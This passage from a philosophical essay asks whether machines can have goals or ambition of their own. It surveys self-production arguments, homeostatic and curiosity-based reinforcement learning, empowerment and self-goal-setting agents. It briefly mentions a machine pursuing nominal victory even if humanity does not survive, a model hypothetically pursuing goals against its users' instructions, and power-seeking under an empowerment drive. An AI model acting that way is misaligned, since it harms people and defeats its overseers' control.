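A program that maximizes this measure takes the risk. If it were designed only to avoid losing, a draw would be worth as much as a win. The program would then choose the safe line, which would score 1 against 0.6 for the risky one.

McCarthy used the same kind of comparison to define deliberate action. A machine's output is deliberate if different intentions would have changed it. The test requires changing the intentions while holding everything else fixed, which McCarthy thought was usually possible only in a simplified model. He gave the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell. They can settle the matter by watching a film, because their shared theory of skiing treats bending the knees and shifting one's weight as separate causes.

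The intentional stance does not settle whether a player has anything at stake. Assuming that the player wants to win predicts the moves equally well for a program with nothing to lose and for a professional who needs the prize money for her rent. The stance also does not settle whether a program's goal belongs to the program or to its designer.

A program's moves can also fit more than one goal. "It wants to win" and "it wants the highest score from its formula for judging positions" predict the same moves until the formula gives a bad position a high score. This kind of gap could make a machine dangerous whether or not it cared about winning. Hong recounts Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that a game-playing machine in charge of nuclear weapons might pursue a nominal victory under its rules even if humanity did not survive.

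Dennett answered that something has desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail. He thought there was no deeper fact to find, even about people. McCarthy was more cautious. He called his reasons "epistemological", meaning that they arise from limits on what people can know, which suggests that a want might disappear for an observer who knew enough. But even an observer with unlimited knowledge would find that the chess program takes risks it would avoid if a draw counted as a win. Ascribing a want to the program therefore describes a real feature of it, even if this doesn't show that anything matters to the program.

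The stance gives less support to calling the program ambitious. An ambitious player who had beaten every opponent would probably look for stronger ones, or for another game to master. The chess program does neither, so calling it ambitious leads to false predictions. People now apply the same stance to language models, and such predictions about them are harder to dismiss in advance.

McCarthy did not expect intelligent machines to need human motives. He thought human motivation had many accidental features, which designers would not be inclined to copy. He considered love and hate, for example, unnecessary for intelligent behaviour, although he thought programmers could probably make computers exhibit them.

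### Motives without reward

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman argued that a machine need not gain anything by satisfying its motives. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he distinguished between motives that arise because a system expects a reward and motives that its architecture generates directly. A system's architecture is the way its parts, such as perception, memory and planning, work together.

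Two hypothetical robots each find a closed box. The first predicts a reward of 5 for opening the box and 2 for leaving it alone, so it opens the box. If its designer reduces the reward for opening boxes to 0, the robot will leave them alone once it has learned about the change. The second robot has a mechanism that adds "find out what is inside" to its list of goals whenever it sees a closed container. It makes a plan, moves furniture out of its way, and returns to the task after an interruption, all without estimating what it will gain. An engineer could make the first robot behave similarly by rewarding it internally for learning, but its curiosity would be reward-based in Sloman's sense.

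The second robot opens the box without expecting any benefit beyond finding out. One could object that finding out must itself be the reward, since otherwise the robot would not bother. But this is true only if "reward" means whatever a system pursues, and in that sense every motive involves a reward by definition, so calling it one explains nothing.

Evolution could produce motives in the same way. A kitten need not know that chasing leaves will make it a better hunter. Natural selection can preserve the mechanism behind the chasing because kittens with it tend to survive, though no kitten chases leaves for that reason. The kitten may enjoy the chase, but the mechanism could work without enjoyment.

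For ambition, the mechanism would have to set a harder goal after each success, across many kinds of activity. A machine with such a mechanism could strive persistently without enjoying success or suffering from failure. This weakens one argument for the feeling claim, that nothing would move a machine to try unless it could take pleasure in succeeding. It does not affect Pettigrove's definition, which makes yearning part of ambition. But a person who keeps taking bigger jobs long after they have stopped giving her pleasure would still seem ambitious, so pleasure, at least, is probably not essential.

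### Whether a machine's motives are borrowed

Somebody has to put the motive-generating mechanism into the machine. In his 1982 article *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky lists the popular suspicion that a computer "is only doing what its programmer told it to". Applied to motives, the suspicion is that the robot's interest in boxes is really its designer's.

However, a machine's goal can differ from its designer's motive. Suppose a programmer bets heavily against his own chess program. He now wants it to lose, but it still plays to win. His earlier wishes explain why the program has that goal, but he no longer shares the goal that explains its moves.

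The objection might instead be that a goal is borrowed if it comes from outside the system. The usual reply is that people did not choose basic motives such as hunger or the desire for approval either. If an outside origin made a motive borrowed, all human ambition would be borrowed from natural selection and upbringing.

Defenders of the objection may answer that natural selection has no purposes, whereas designers make machines for their own purposes. But people bred sheepdogs to have an urge to herd because it was useful to farmers, and the urge still belongs to the dog.

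A more promising answer is that people can examine and revise their motives. A woman may realise that she got her ambition from her father, and then decide to keep it or give it up. McCarthy noted in 1979 that machines rarely had beliefs about beliefs, and a machine without such beliefs could hardly examine its own motives. The ability to do so separated people from the programs of the time, but it cannot be what makes a motive one's own. A sheepdog does not examine its urge to herd, yet the urge is its own, and a designer could try to build a machine that reviews and revises its goals.

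The sheepdog comparison also has a limit. People readily accept that the urge to herd is the dog's own partly because a sheepdog with no sheep becomes restless and seems to suffer, whereas the robot is no worse off if every box stays shut. The reply therefore defeats the objection about origins, but anyone who thinks that having a motive means caring whether it is satisfied can still deny that the robot has one.

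## The argument that only living things can strive (1972–2026)

A sheepdog and a robot that opens boxes differ in an obvious way, which is that the dog is alive. Some biologists and philosophers think this is why the urge to herd belongs to the dog, while the robot's interest in boxes belongs to nobody but its designer. They have built the most developed defence of the body claim on this difference:

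1. A living system continuously makes and repairs itself.
2. Its existence is precarious, because it dies if this activity stops.
3. Events can therefore go well or badly for the system itself.
4. The system therefore has goals of its own, beginning with staying alive.
5. A computer does not make itself, and it does not have to act to stay in existence.
6. A computer's goals are therefore always someone else's.

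Jonas had argued much of this in the 1950s, but he thought natural science could not explain need. Later writers think it can, by describing how an organism is organised.

Steps 1 to 4 describe one way for a system to have goals of its own, but step 6 follows only if there is no other way. Similarly, inheriting a house makes someone its owner, but people can also buy one. Defenders therefore have to show that self-production is the only source of a system's own goals, which most of the replies to them deny.

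### How self-production came to explain purpose

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to describe how a living system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell does this. Its metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and assemble into working parts, including a membrane, but only under the chemical conditions inside the cell. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling which nutrients, salts and wastes pass through it. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, and other firms build and repair the factory. Maturana and Varela call such a system "allopoietic", meaning that it produces something other than itself.

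Maturana and Varela thought that purpose belonged to an observer's description of an organism, not to the organism itself. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant* (2002), he and Andreas Weber drew on Kant and Jonas to argue that an organism has a point of view because it must keep producing itself. To the organism, sugar is food and acid is a threat, although neither is better than the other in purely chemical terms.

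Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in this reasoning in 2005. A cell either produces itself or does not, so autopoiesis alone cannot explain why one condition is worse than another for a cell that is still alive. Suppose a cell survives between 10°C and 40°C. At 38°C it is producing itself whether the temperature is rising or falling, but only a rising temperature threatens it. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. The system must be able to detect whether it is approaching the limits of its survival and act to move away from them. Bacteria do something like this when they change direction because food is becoming scarcer or a poison more concentrated.

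Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to artificial intelligence in 2009. They argued that a body with sensors and wheels is not enough to make a robot's surroundings meaningful to it, as many researchers had hoped, if the robot's existence does not depend on what it does. They called for systems that generate their own identity and regulate their interactions with the world to preserve that identity. Because they presented these as requirements for designers to meet, they left open the possibility that an artificial system could have goals of its own.

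### Whether needing electricity is enough

Computers also need energy, so if precariousness means only needing energy, step 5 looks doubtful. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, dealt with this objection in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), a paper on artificial life. She distinguished three senses of "metabolism", each stricter than the last.

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist. The biologist Tom Ray created strings of computer code that copied themselves, evolved and competed for space in a network's memory, and he regarded them as new forms of life. They metabolise in this sense because they would stop existing if someone unplugged the computers.

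A stricter sense requires each individual to have its own energy supply and use it to power its activity. The robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950 met this condition. They moved about the floor on battery power and stopped from time to time to recharge. Boden accepted that such robots would count as alive if this were the right criterion.

Biologists, however, define metabolism more strictly still, as an organism's use of energy to build and maintain its body as well as to move it. A tortoise robot with a flat battery stops moving but its shell and wheels stay intact, whereas a starved dog decays. By this definition, neither Ray's code nor the robots of the time metabolised, and neither does a language model running in a data centre.

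Boden's strictest sense still allows for artificial life made from suitable chemicals. Jaeger likewise predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. So the argument separates systems that maintain themselves from systems that do not, whether they are natural or artificial. An engineered cell could qualify as self-maintaining.

### Boden on needs

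In a lecture at Cambridge in June 2018, which she adapted for the magazine *Aeon*, Boden argued that computers cannot have needs. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018) begins with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who discovers late in life that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden writes that this makes him different from other people but not from computers. According to The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), people often asked her whether robots would take over society, and she answered that "they certainly won't want to".

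A critical blog post by Rhys Taylor (2018), *Three rules for any article on AI*, reproduces the central passages of Boden's argument. Boden uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, love and esteem to self-fulfilment. Esteem includes status and prestige, so ambition has a place on the list. Boden thinks that the many goals people take from their culture all ultimately rest on needs. In her example, a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread may be hungry, but he may also hope to rise socially by serving cucumber sandwiches to Lady Bracknell, or to get into *The Guinness Book of Records* by eating fifty loaves.

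Boden argues that computers have no needs. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it felt no satisfaction, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when a computer beat him at chess in 1997. A program can work well without company or respect. She holds that only living organisms exist autonomously, and that it makes no sense to ascribe needs to anything else. She adds that we can always explain why a computer is following a goal by referring to some person's goals.

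That last point concerns where a goal came from, and a farmer's purposes also explain why sheepdogs herd. The case therefore depends on whether anything could matter to a machine. Rhys Taylor objects that needing and wanting are different. He argues that anything that propagates has requirements like those at the bottom of Maslow's list, whether or not it wants them met. A tomato plant withers without water, but few people would say that it longs for rain. This objection applies to the inference from step 3 to step 4, because drought can be bad for a plant without the plant caring about it in the way Kasparov cared about losing.

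Boden therefore needs to identify something that turns need into caring and give a reason to think that machines cannot have it. Social life is not enough, because a child who somehow grew up alone would still want things, and programs can interact with people and with one another. The feeling of hunger is a better candidate. But if the feeling helps to make people eat, an engineer might in principle build something that has the same effect, and if it has no effect on behaviour, it cannot explain why people look for food. Boden shows convincingly that human motives are richer than anything in AlphaGo, but she does not show why only organisms could have them.

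### Goals set from outside

Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, argues that every organism's primary goal is to go on making itself, and that nobody gave it that goal. To achieve it, the organism must act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. None of this takes thought or intention. An algorithm, Jaeger says, gets its instructions, data and objective from people, and always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation.

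Jaeger thinks engineers still specify the objective in machine learning, though he allows that this is harder to see because they do it indirectly. A language model's task is to find patterns in text in order to complete phrases, and in his view it will never set goals of its own. He calls the chance of its achieving an organism's kind of agency "almost infinitesimally small", and he does not think a robot body would change this.

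"From outside" can mean that a goal originates elsewhere or that it serves someone else. If the origin matters, the bacterium's goal also comes from outside, because natural selection shaped its swimming. If Jaeger means that the goal serves someone else, he has identified a real difference, since swimming towards food keeps the bacterium alive, while completing phrases does nothing to maintain a language model. But herding maintains a sheepdog only through the farmer who feeds it, and the urge to herd is still the dog's own. So a goal can be one's own without serving one's survival. Jaeger could reply that a being must have some goals that serve its survival before others can become its own. He would then have to explain how those other goals become its own, and why the process can start only with survival goals.

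An older argument gives a better reason for tying goals to survival. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) recounts the philosopher Paul Ziff's view that a robot's behaviour depends on its maker's whim. One could build a robot that acted tired after lifting a feather, or cried out in pain when gently stroked. Its cries would be evidence of its maker's taste, but not of anything about the robot. An animal's behaviour cannot be that arbitrary, because an animal that fled from food and rested in fires would soon be dead. What counts as good for it therefore does not depend on anyone's decision.

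Ziff's argument applies only to robots that lose nothing by responding badly, though he meant it to cover robots in general. A machine that had to find its own energy and avoid damage would be under a similar constraint, and engineers have tried to build such machines.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen applies the argument to language models. He argues that an organism has a drive to keep itself going, and that evolution has given it internal mechanisms that favour whatever helps it do so. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, its sense of taste immediately corrects a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. In humans, and probably other mammals, such mechanisms also make it possible to imagine several futures and choose one as a goal. Heylighen calls this ability autotely, from the Greek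 for "self" and "goal". He calls language models allotelic because they can form goals only to serve goals that users give them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a conference for 200 people. The agent decides to find a hall, compare caterers and send reminders to a speaker who has not replied. Nobody listed these goals, but they matter only because of the request and lapse if the user cancels the conference, whereas nobody can cancel a thirsty animal's goal of finding water. On Heylighen's account, the cancellation leaves the agent with no goals. A human organiser would also stop looking for a hall and caterers, but she would keep the goals that made her take the job, such as paying her rent.

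He also points out that an AI system does nothing to secure its own electricity. If the power failed, the system would stop, and data centre staff would have to restore it. In this respect it resembles Butler's machines, whose attendants met all their needs.

Heylighen says that training on human text and human approval gives language models "acquired preferences", which let them closely imitate human judgements of value. He describes reinforcement learning as a form of the process by which an animal's internal mechanisms select its actions, so a trained network and an animal both favour some responses because similar ones succeeded before. The remaining difference is that the animal's mechanisms serve its own survival, while the network's serve its users. This is a difference in what the preferences are for, and it is less clear why it should determine whether the network's preferences are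 its own.

Heylighen also argues that biological values persist and keep their force when no user is present, whereas a model's do not. This is partly an empirical claim. If researchers found that a model kept pursuing something across unrelated tasks and against its users' instructions, he would have to give up this argument, although he could still say that nothing was at stake for the model.

### The version that rests on feeling

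A defender might accept that need is not enough for wanting and argue that feeling is also required. The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects need and feeling in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition. According to Seth, the brain works by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Its most important predictions concern the body, because its primary function is to keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen where they need to be. In his account, emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation from within, which is why they involve a sense that things are going well or badly.

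If Seth is right, thirst involves both a tendency to move towards water and an experience of things going badly, which comes from a body that is actually short of water. He argues that the drive behind thirst has no lowest level, because each cell also maintains itself. In a computer, by contrast, engineers have deliberately separated the program from the hardware that runs it. The program can be copied unchanged to another machine, and it does not help maintain either machine.

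Seth adds that simulating a thing does not usually produce it, and that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. But a program that simulates a chess player really does play chess. The dispute about machines that want things is largely over whether simulating wanting also produces it. Sloman's box-opening robot suggests that simulation can produce the part of wanting that organises behaviour, though it may well not produce the pain of going without.

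Seth acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument that consciousness requires life, and that his position is a minority view. His most direct evidence is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak support for a claim about machines, because until recently nothing nonliving was even a candidate for consciousness. He does not rule out artificial consciousness, and he worries more about brain-like tissue grown from stem cells than about language models.

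Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) give a more radical version of the argument in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. They argue that living systems exist by "valuing life and eluding death", and that a computer can only mimic this. They use "experience" to mean mainly the process of living through events, which continues in dreamless sleep, and only secondarily the way things feel. This moves their view away from feeling in the ordinary sense and back towards self-production. Their view also depends on idealism, the doctrine that experience, not matter, is fundamental, so it will persuade few people who are not already drawn to idealism.

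### Other ways for a goal to be one's own

Some researchers accept that a system's goals must mean something to the system itself, but deny that only living systems can have such goals. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) dispute step 4 by arguing that a bacterium, like a program, does only what its state and the forces acting on it determine. If following rules prevents a program from having concerns, it also prevents a bacterium from having them. They think a system needs to see itself as pursuing goals, with limited abilities, in a world that can get in its way.

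Botelho and colleagues wrote software that starts with no information about its goals and learns about them by observing its own behavior. If its records show that it keeps moving three blocks until A rests on B and B rests on C, it can infer that it behaves as if that stack were its goal. It can also learn what each move requires and changes, and that B must go onto C before A goes onto B. It can then explain an earlier move by what that move contributed to the stack. The researchers call the result a "cold" concern because the program has information about what matters to its goals but no feeling about it. They leave felt concerns to future research.

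Botelho and colleagues' comparison with bacteria is an objection to Ziff, who counted a robot's programming against it. It is a weaker objection to Jaeger or Heylighen, who can agree that bacteria follow the laws of physics and say that what matters is how a bacterium maintains itself. Botelho and colleagues' positive proposal also has problems. They accept that a system may see itself as having goals even when goals do not determine its behaviour, so seeing itself this way does not show that the goals are real. Such a self-image also seems unnecessary for having goals, since a sheepdog cares about sheep without any theory of its own conduct. The proposal fits human ambition better than animal wants, because ambitious people usually think of themselves as aiming at success and judge events by whether they help.

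In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis approached the question with an experiment on simulated creatures called "animats". They move left or right while blocks fall towards them one at a time, and they score by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Each has a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements in between. The networks began with no connections. The computer then copied the more successful animats, with random mutations, for 60,000 generations in each of 50 separate populations.

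Animats that never made a mistake evolved in 13 of the 50 populations. Seven of the 13 had networks in which signals ran only one way, from sensors to motors, and the other six had feedback between elements. Albantakis compared one animat of each kind. Both can be described equally well as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

She first asked whether the networks contained information about the blocks beyond what their sensors were currently detecting. They contained little. Larger animats, with ten hidden elements and a similar task, still had only about 0.6 of a bit, less than the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Such measures are also limited as evidence about ownership, because an investigator chooses which features of the world to look for. They show what an observer can learn from the network, but not whether anything in it matters to the animat.

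Albantakis therefore turned to integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness based on how a system's parts affect one another. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information lost by dividing the system in the least damaging way. Φ is zero in the one-way network because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. It is above zero in the other network because two hidden elements constrain each other. Albantakis concludes that these two elements form an entity with its own boundary, while the one-way network is a set of switches that only an observer would treat as a single thing. She argues that a goal can be meaningful to a system only if the system is an entity in its own right.

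This result challenges step 5 by replacing the test. Neither animat makes itself or has a metabolism, yet only one meets what Albantakis regards as a condition for having goals. They behave equally well, so their behaviour does not show which one meets it. Albantakis agrees with Seth and Jaeger that one must look at what a system is as well as what it does.

The experiment does not show that the integrated animat has a goal. Its two linked elements can register at most that something is one way and not another, which is too little to represent catching small blocks. Integration is at best necessary for owning a goal. The theory also requires information to exist in physical mechanisms, so its conclusion applies to a network built as a circuit, but not necessarily to a program that simulates one. That conclusion depends on the theory being correct. The experiment at least shows that self-production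 is not the only possible explanation of what makes a goal a system's own, and defenders of the life argument have to rule out the others.

*Machine wanting* suggests another condition, that human wants guide behaviour from within a larger field of neural activity that contains the behaviour. An ordinary computer might simulate this arrangement, but it may work better in new hardware that physically contains the behaviour. On this proposal, the obstacle to building machines that want things would be an engineering problem.

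### From need to ambition

If the life argument is right that only living things have goals of their own, and ambition requires such goals, then no computer can be ambitious. A computer could still pursue success for somebody else. A user might tell an agent to make her company the largest in its market, then in the next market, and so on without end. Heylighen would call these goals derived, and the ambition would be the user's. Her competitors would face much the same behaviour whether the ambition was hers or the agent's.

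The argument also does not explain ambition, since most living things have none. A need usually ends once it is met, much as a thermostat stops heating at its set point. A hungry dog lies down once it has eaten enough, and does not aim for a larger meal the next day.

Some biological processes do lack such a limit. Heylighen counts growth and reproduction, along with survival, among the basic values of organisms. If the food lasted, a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes would have more than a billion descendants after ten hours, or 30 divisions. But no bacterium aims at that total, which results from many separate cycles of growth and division that each come to an end.

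The way bacteria find food is a closer parallel. A bacterium responds to whether its surroundings are getting better or worse, so no fixed concentration of sugar will necessarily satisfy it. It is like the sales program that raised its own target in this respect. The bacterium still has no ambition, even though, according to step 4, it owns its goal and the program does not. It cannot treat anything else as success, and it has no concern with its rank among other bacteria. Making the sales program alive would therefore not make it ambitious, because it would still lack generality and any concern with rank.

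Boden's use of Maslow does not bridge the gap, even though esteem is on his list of needs. She says herself that a person can survive, unhappily, with only the needs for food, shelter and safety met. The need for esteem is therefore not part of the precariousness in step 2, and organisms' need to maintain themselves cannot by itself explain it.

Ambition can work against survival. A climber who risks her life to be first up a mountain puts success above staying alive. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception to the rule that organisms try to continue existing, and explains most cases by the benefit to relatives or other members of the species. But the climber's ascent has no obvious benefit for her relatives. If people can be ambitious at the expense of their own survival, anyone who claims that ambition requires having one's survival at stake needs to explain why.

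The best explanation available to defenders is that caring begins with survival and then spreads. A child cares first about food and warmth, then about her parents' approval, and later about prizes and promotions. This is a believable account of how people develop, but it rules out ambitious machines only if nothing can come to care about success in any other way. No version of the argument, from Maturana and Varela to Heylighen, has established that.

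Heylighen explains the pursuit of rank by adding a different premise, that organisms had to compete for scarce resources. Social animals therefore evolved dominance hierarchies, he argues, and the same instinct leads people to compete for wealth, power and status. This would explain a good deal about human ambition, but the explanation relies on competition under natural selection, because an organism with no rivals would have to make and repair itself just as constantly and would have nobody to outrank.

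## Machines built with needs, curiosity or self-chosen goals (1991–2026)

If living things have goals because they can come to harm, engineers could try to build machines that can come to harm too. Man and Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They complained that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They suggested that a machine would have a goal of its own if it had to preserve itself by homeostasis, keeping quantities such as temperature and energy within the limits it needs to survive. They wanted to build such machines from the soft materials used in recent robotics, and thought the machines might come to care about their own actions.

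Other researchers have given machines drives that have little to do with survival, such as curiosity or a tendency to seek control. Each drive is a formula the machine uses to compute its own reward, so one can work out what satisfies the drive and whether it ever stops.

### A need that ends at its set point

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer simply decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from bodily need instead. Each internal quantity has a set point, the level at which the body works best. In the simplest version, with one quantity, the drive is the distance from the set point, and the reward is the fall in the drive:

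drive = |set point − current level|

reward = drive before − drive after

If an agent's set point for energy is 10, a meal that raises its energy from 4 to 7 reduces its drive from 6 to 3 and gives a reward of 3. The same meal eaten at 10 raises its energy to 13 and its drive from 0 to 3, giving a reward of −3.

Keramati and Gutkin also considered drives that grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, going from 4 to 7 gives a reward of 36 − 9 = 27, while going from 7 to 10 gives only 9. Food is then more rewarding to a hungrier agent, which fits the finding that hungrier rats work harder for it.

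They proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its deviations from the set point over time. The proof requires the agent to discount future rewards, counting them for less the later they come. Without discounting, an agent that went from 4 up to 13 and back to the set point of 10 would earn 3 + 3 = 6, the same as going straight to 10, so it would have no reason to avoid the detour.

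In one of their simulations, thirsty agents could peck a key for water. They pecked faster as they learned what the key did, then stopped as they reached the set point, because drinking more would have taken them past it. A drive like this makes an agent strive whenever the need returns and, like a thermostat, stop once the need is met. An agent whose energy starts at 4 can earn at most 6, then nothing more until its energy falls again.

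The formula gives a different result if the set point can move. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports a suggestion that people treat financial goals as set points. If someone reaches a savings target of 10,000 and raises it to 15,000, she is now 5,000 short, and her drive returns although she has lost nothing. The paper also describes a version of the theory that Keramati, Gutkin and a colleague used to model cocaine addiction, in which the simulated user takes more and more of the drug. An escalating appetite is therefore not enough for ambition, since an addict's appetite may be for only one thing.

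### Whether a machine's need is real

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticizes earlier work on homeostasis in neural networks because the designers had told their systems to keep certain arbitrary values within a range, but the systems' functioning didn't depend on whether they did. For example, a programmer can call any number "energy" and give it a set point of 10, but the program will run just as well when the number is 4.

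Man and colleagues tried to make a network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits really depend on the digits. The digits 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, which determines how strongly each new example changes the network, and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. At intervals the network guessed which digit a picture showed, then tested two versions of itself on recent pictures, one with the changed rate and one with the present rate. It "ingested" the digit only if the change improved its accuracy. The researchers compare the network to someone who needs a drink now and then to regulate her alertness and has to tell coffee from beer.

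They then kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so that a picture of a 0 might count as a 9. When they made a swap after every 100 pictures, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. With no swaps, the constant-rate network did slightly better. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, so the experiment does not show that giving a network needs is the best way to make it this flexible.

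It is also doubtful that the network was very vulnerable. It can become worse at learning, but a mistake can't kill it. In the program outline that Man and colleagues published, the effect on the learning rate also depends on the digit the network guesses, not the true digit. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effects of beer, whereas this network would get the effects of coffee.

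A robot that has to keep its battery charged has a more convincing need, and Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic reinforcement learning also works in physical systems. Those who think needs require life will answer that a robot with a flat battery does not decay. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, takes the possibility of machines with needs seriously and wants to prevent it. He argues that machines able to find their own energy and reproduce could be dangerous even with very little intelligence, as bacteria are. He recommends engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings.

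In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) doubt that bodily need is a special source of motivation. They argue that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could motivate an agent too. This is plausible in their sense of motivation, which is whatever directs behaviour towards some states over others. But it does not answer Jonas's question of what the agent stands to lose. Their example is an imaginary language model that earns money on the internet by selling code and data processing. They assume that its computing power and energy are practically free, so it would lose nothing if it failed to earn money.

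### Rewards for learning

Curiosity does not depend on a shortage. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces programs with something like curiosity back at least to Douglas Lenat's AM of 1976, which used rules of thumb about what was interesting to direct its searches. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber showed how to produce curiosity and boredom with reinforcement learning. He saw no need for a separate system, because the mechanism that learns to reach ordinary goals can also learn to seek new knowledge if rewarded for it.

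The obvious way to do this is to reward a machine for being surprised, so that it goes wherever its predictions are poor. But nobody can predict the static on an untuned television, so such a machine might watch it forever. The remedy is to reward learning progress, the improvement in the machine's predictions:

reward = earlier error − later error

If a robot practises pushing a ball and its prediction error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.2. It gets no reward for watching static, because its error stays at 0.5, or for opening a drawer it has opened so often that its error stays at 0.02.

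The rewards from any one task add up to the total fall in error. A robot whose error starts at 0.5 can earn no more than 0.5 from the ball, however long it practises, unless it forgets what it has learned. It therefore does better to move on once it has nearly mastered a task. The robot doesn't need a programmer's rule to raise the standard, as the sales program did, because each improvement leaves less reward to earn from the same task.

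*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a physical robot placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to handle. The robot began with what was easy to learn and gradually turned to harder things, avoiding situations in which it could learn nothing.

Learning progress provides much of the generality that the sales program lacked, because a robot's errors can decrease in any activity where it makes predictions. It is less effective at producing persistence. A pianist who wants to win a competition may keep practising through two years without improvement, but a robot driven by learning progress would soon switch to something else. It would also stop trying to win once it could win reliably. Its drive is closer to the cabinetmaker's achievement motive than to ambition.

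O'Reilly (2020) argues in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* that people weigh goals differently when choosing one and when pursuing it. They choose cautiously, but once they have started, they find giving up unpleasant even if they no longer value the result very much. An engineer could imitate this missing tendency in a robot by adding a penalty for abandoning a goal. The robot would then persist through periods without progress, but it would also waste time on some hopeless tasks.

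### Control as a reward

A machine could also seek control over its surroundings. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its later states, as measured by what its sensors detect:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later states)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

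Imagine a square grid surrounded by walls. An agent has five moves: one cell north, south, east or west, or staying where it is. In the centre these lead to five different cells, but in a corner two of them run into walls and leave the agent where it was:

centre: log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits

corner: log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

An agent rewarded for empowerment will therefore leave the corner for the centre. If it looks two moves ahead on a large grid, it can reach 13 cells from the centre and 6 from the corner, so its empowerment is about 3.70 bits at the centre and 2.58 bits in the corner. Empowerment counts only outcomes the agent can control. If the floor is so slippery that the agent's choice of move doesn't affect where it ends up, its empowerment is zero, however much it moves about.

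On the empty grid, an agent with this drive stops at the centre. If there is a locked door with more rooms behind it, picking up the key increases what the agent can do, as would getting a tool or a vehicle. In a rich enough world there may always be more control to gain, so the drive can be as open-ended as the wish for success. It is also general, because control is useful for many purposes, a point developed in studies of power in decision problems.

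Of the three drives, empowerment looks most like ambition, but it rewards the agent for what it could do, regardless of what it achieves. An agent at the centre has no reason to use its options except to get more. It could still be ambitious, since a politician who collects offices with no idea what to do with them would certainly count as ambitious. Better reasons to deny that the agent is ambitious are that somebody else chose the measure and that the agent doesn't compare itself with anyone.

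### Machines that choose their own goals

The robot on the play mat tended to explore, but did not set itself a task such as putting the ball in a box. In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues reviewed machines that do set their own tasks, which they call autotelic agents. Such an agent represents possible goals, selects one, tries to reach it and rewards itself for success.

The agent needs a rule for selecting goals. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* (2015) describes one approach, which is to estimate the chance of reaching each goal. Some models make a goal attractive when this chance is low, others while it is rising. Suppose the agent's success rate at stacking two blocks has stayed at 90%, its rate at stacking four has risen from 20% to 50%, and its rate at stacking forty has stayed at zero. Under the first rule it would try to stack forty blocks, probably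 forever, whereas under the second it would practise stacking four.

The second rule is hard to apply when there are many goals. With 10,000 goals and ten attempts at each, an agent would need 100,000 attempts to estimate its success rates once, and by then many of the estimates would be out of date. Loris Gaven and colleagues addressed this problem in *MAGELLAN* (2025), using an agent built on a language model, with goals expressed in words. The agent learns to predict its chance of success from a goal's wording, and estimates its progress by comparing current predictions with earlier ones. Because goals with related meanings get similar predictions, getting better at growing one kind of plant can raise the agent's estimate for a kind it has never tried.

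Gaven and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated text environment. Of the methods they compared, only MAGELLAN enabled an agent to master all of a large, changing set of goals. This makes the generality of ambition seem much more attainable than it did for the sales program, because one agent can work towards thousands of goals and keep turning to those it can still get better at. But the agent chose only among goals that the researchers supplied.

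### Whether the chosen goals belong to the machine

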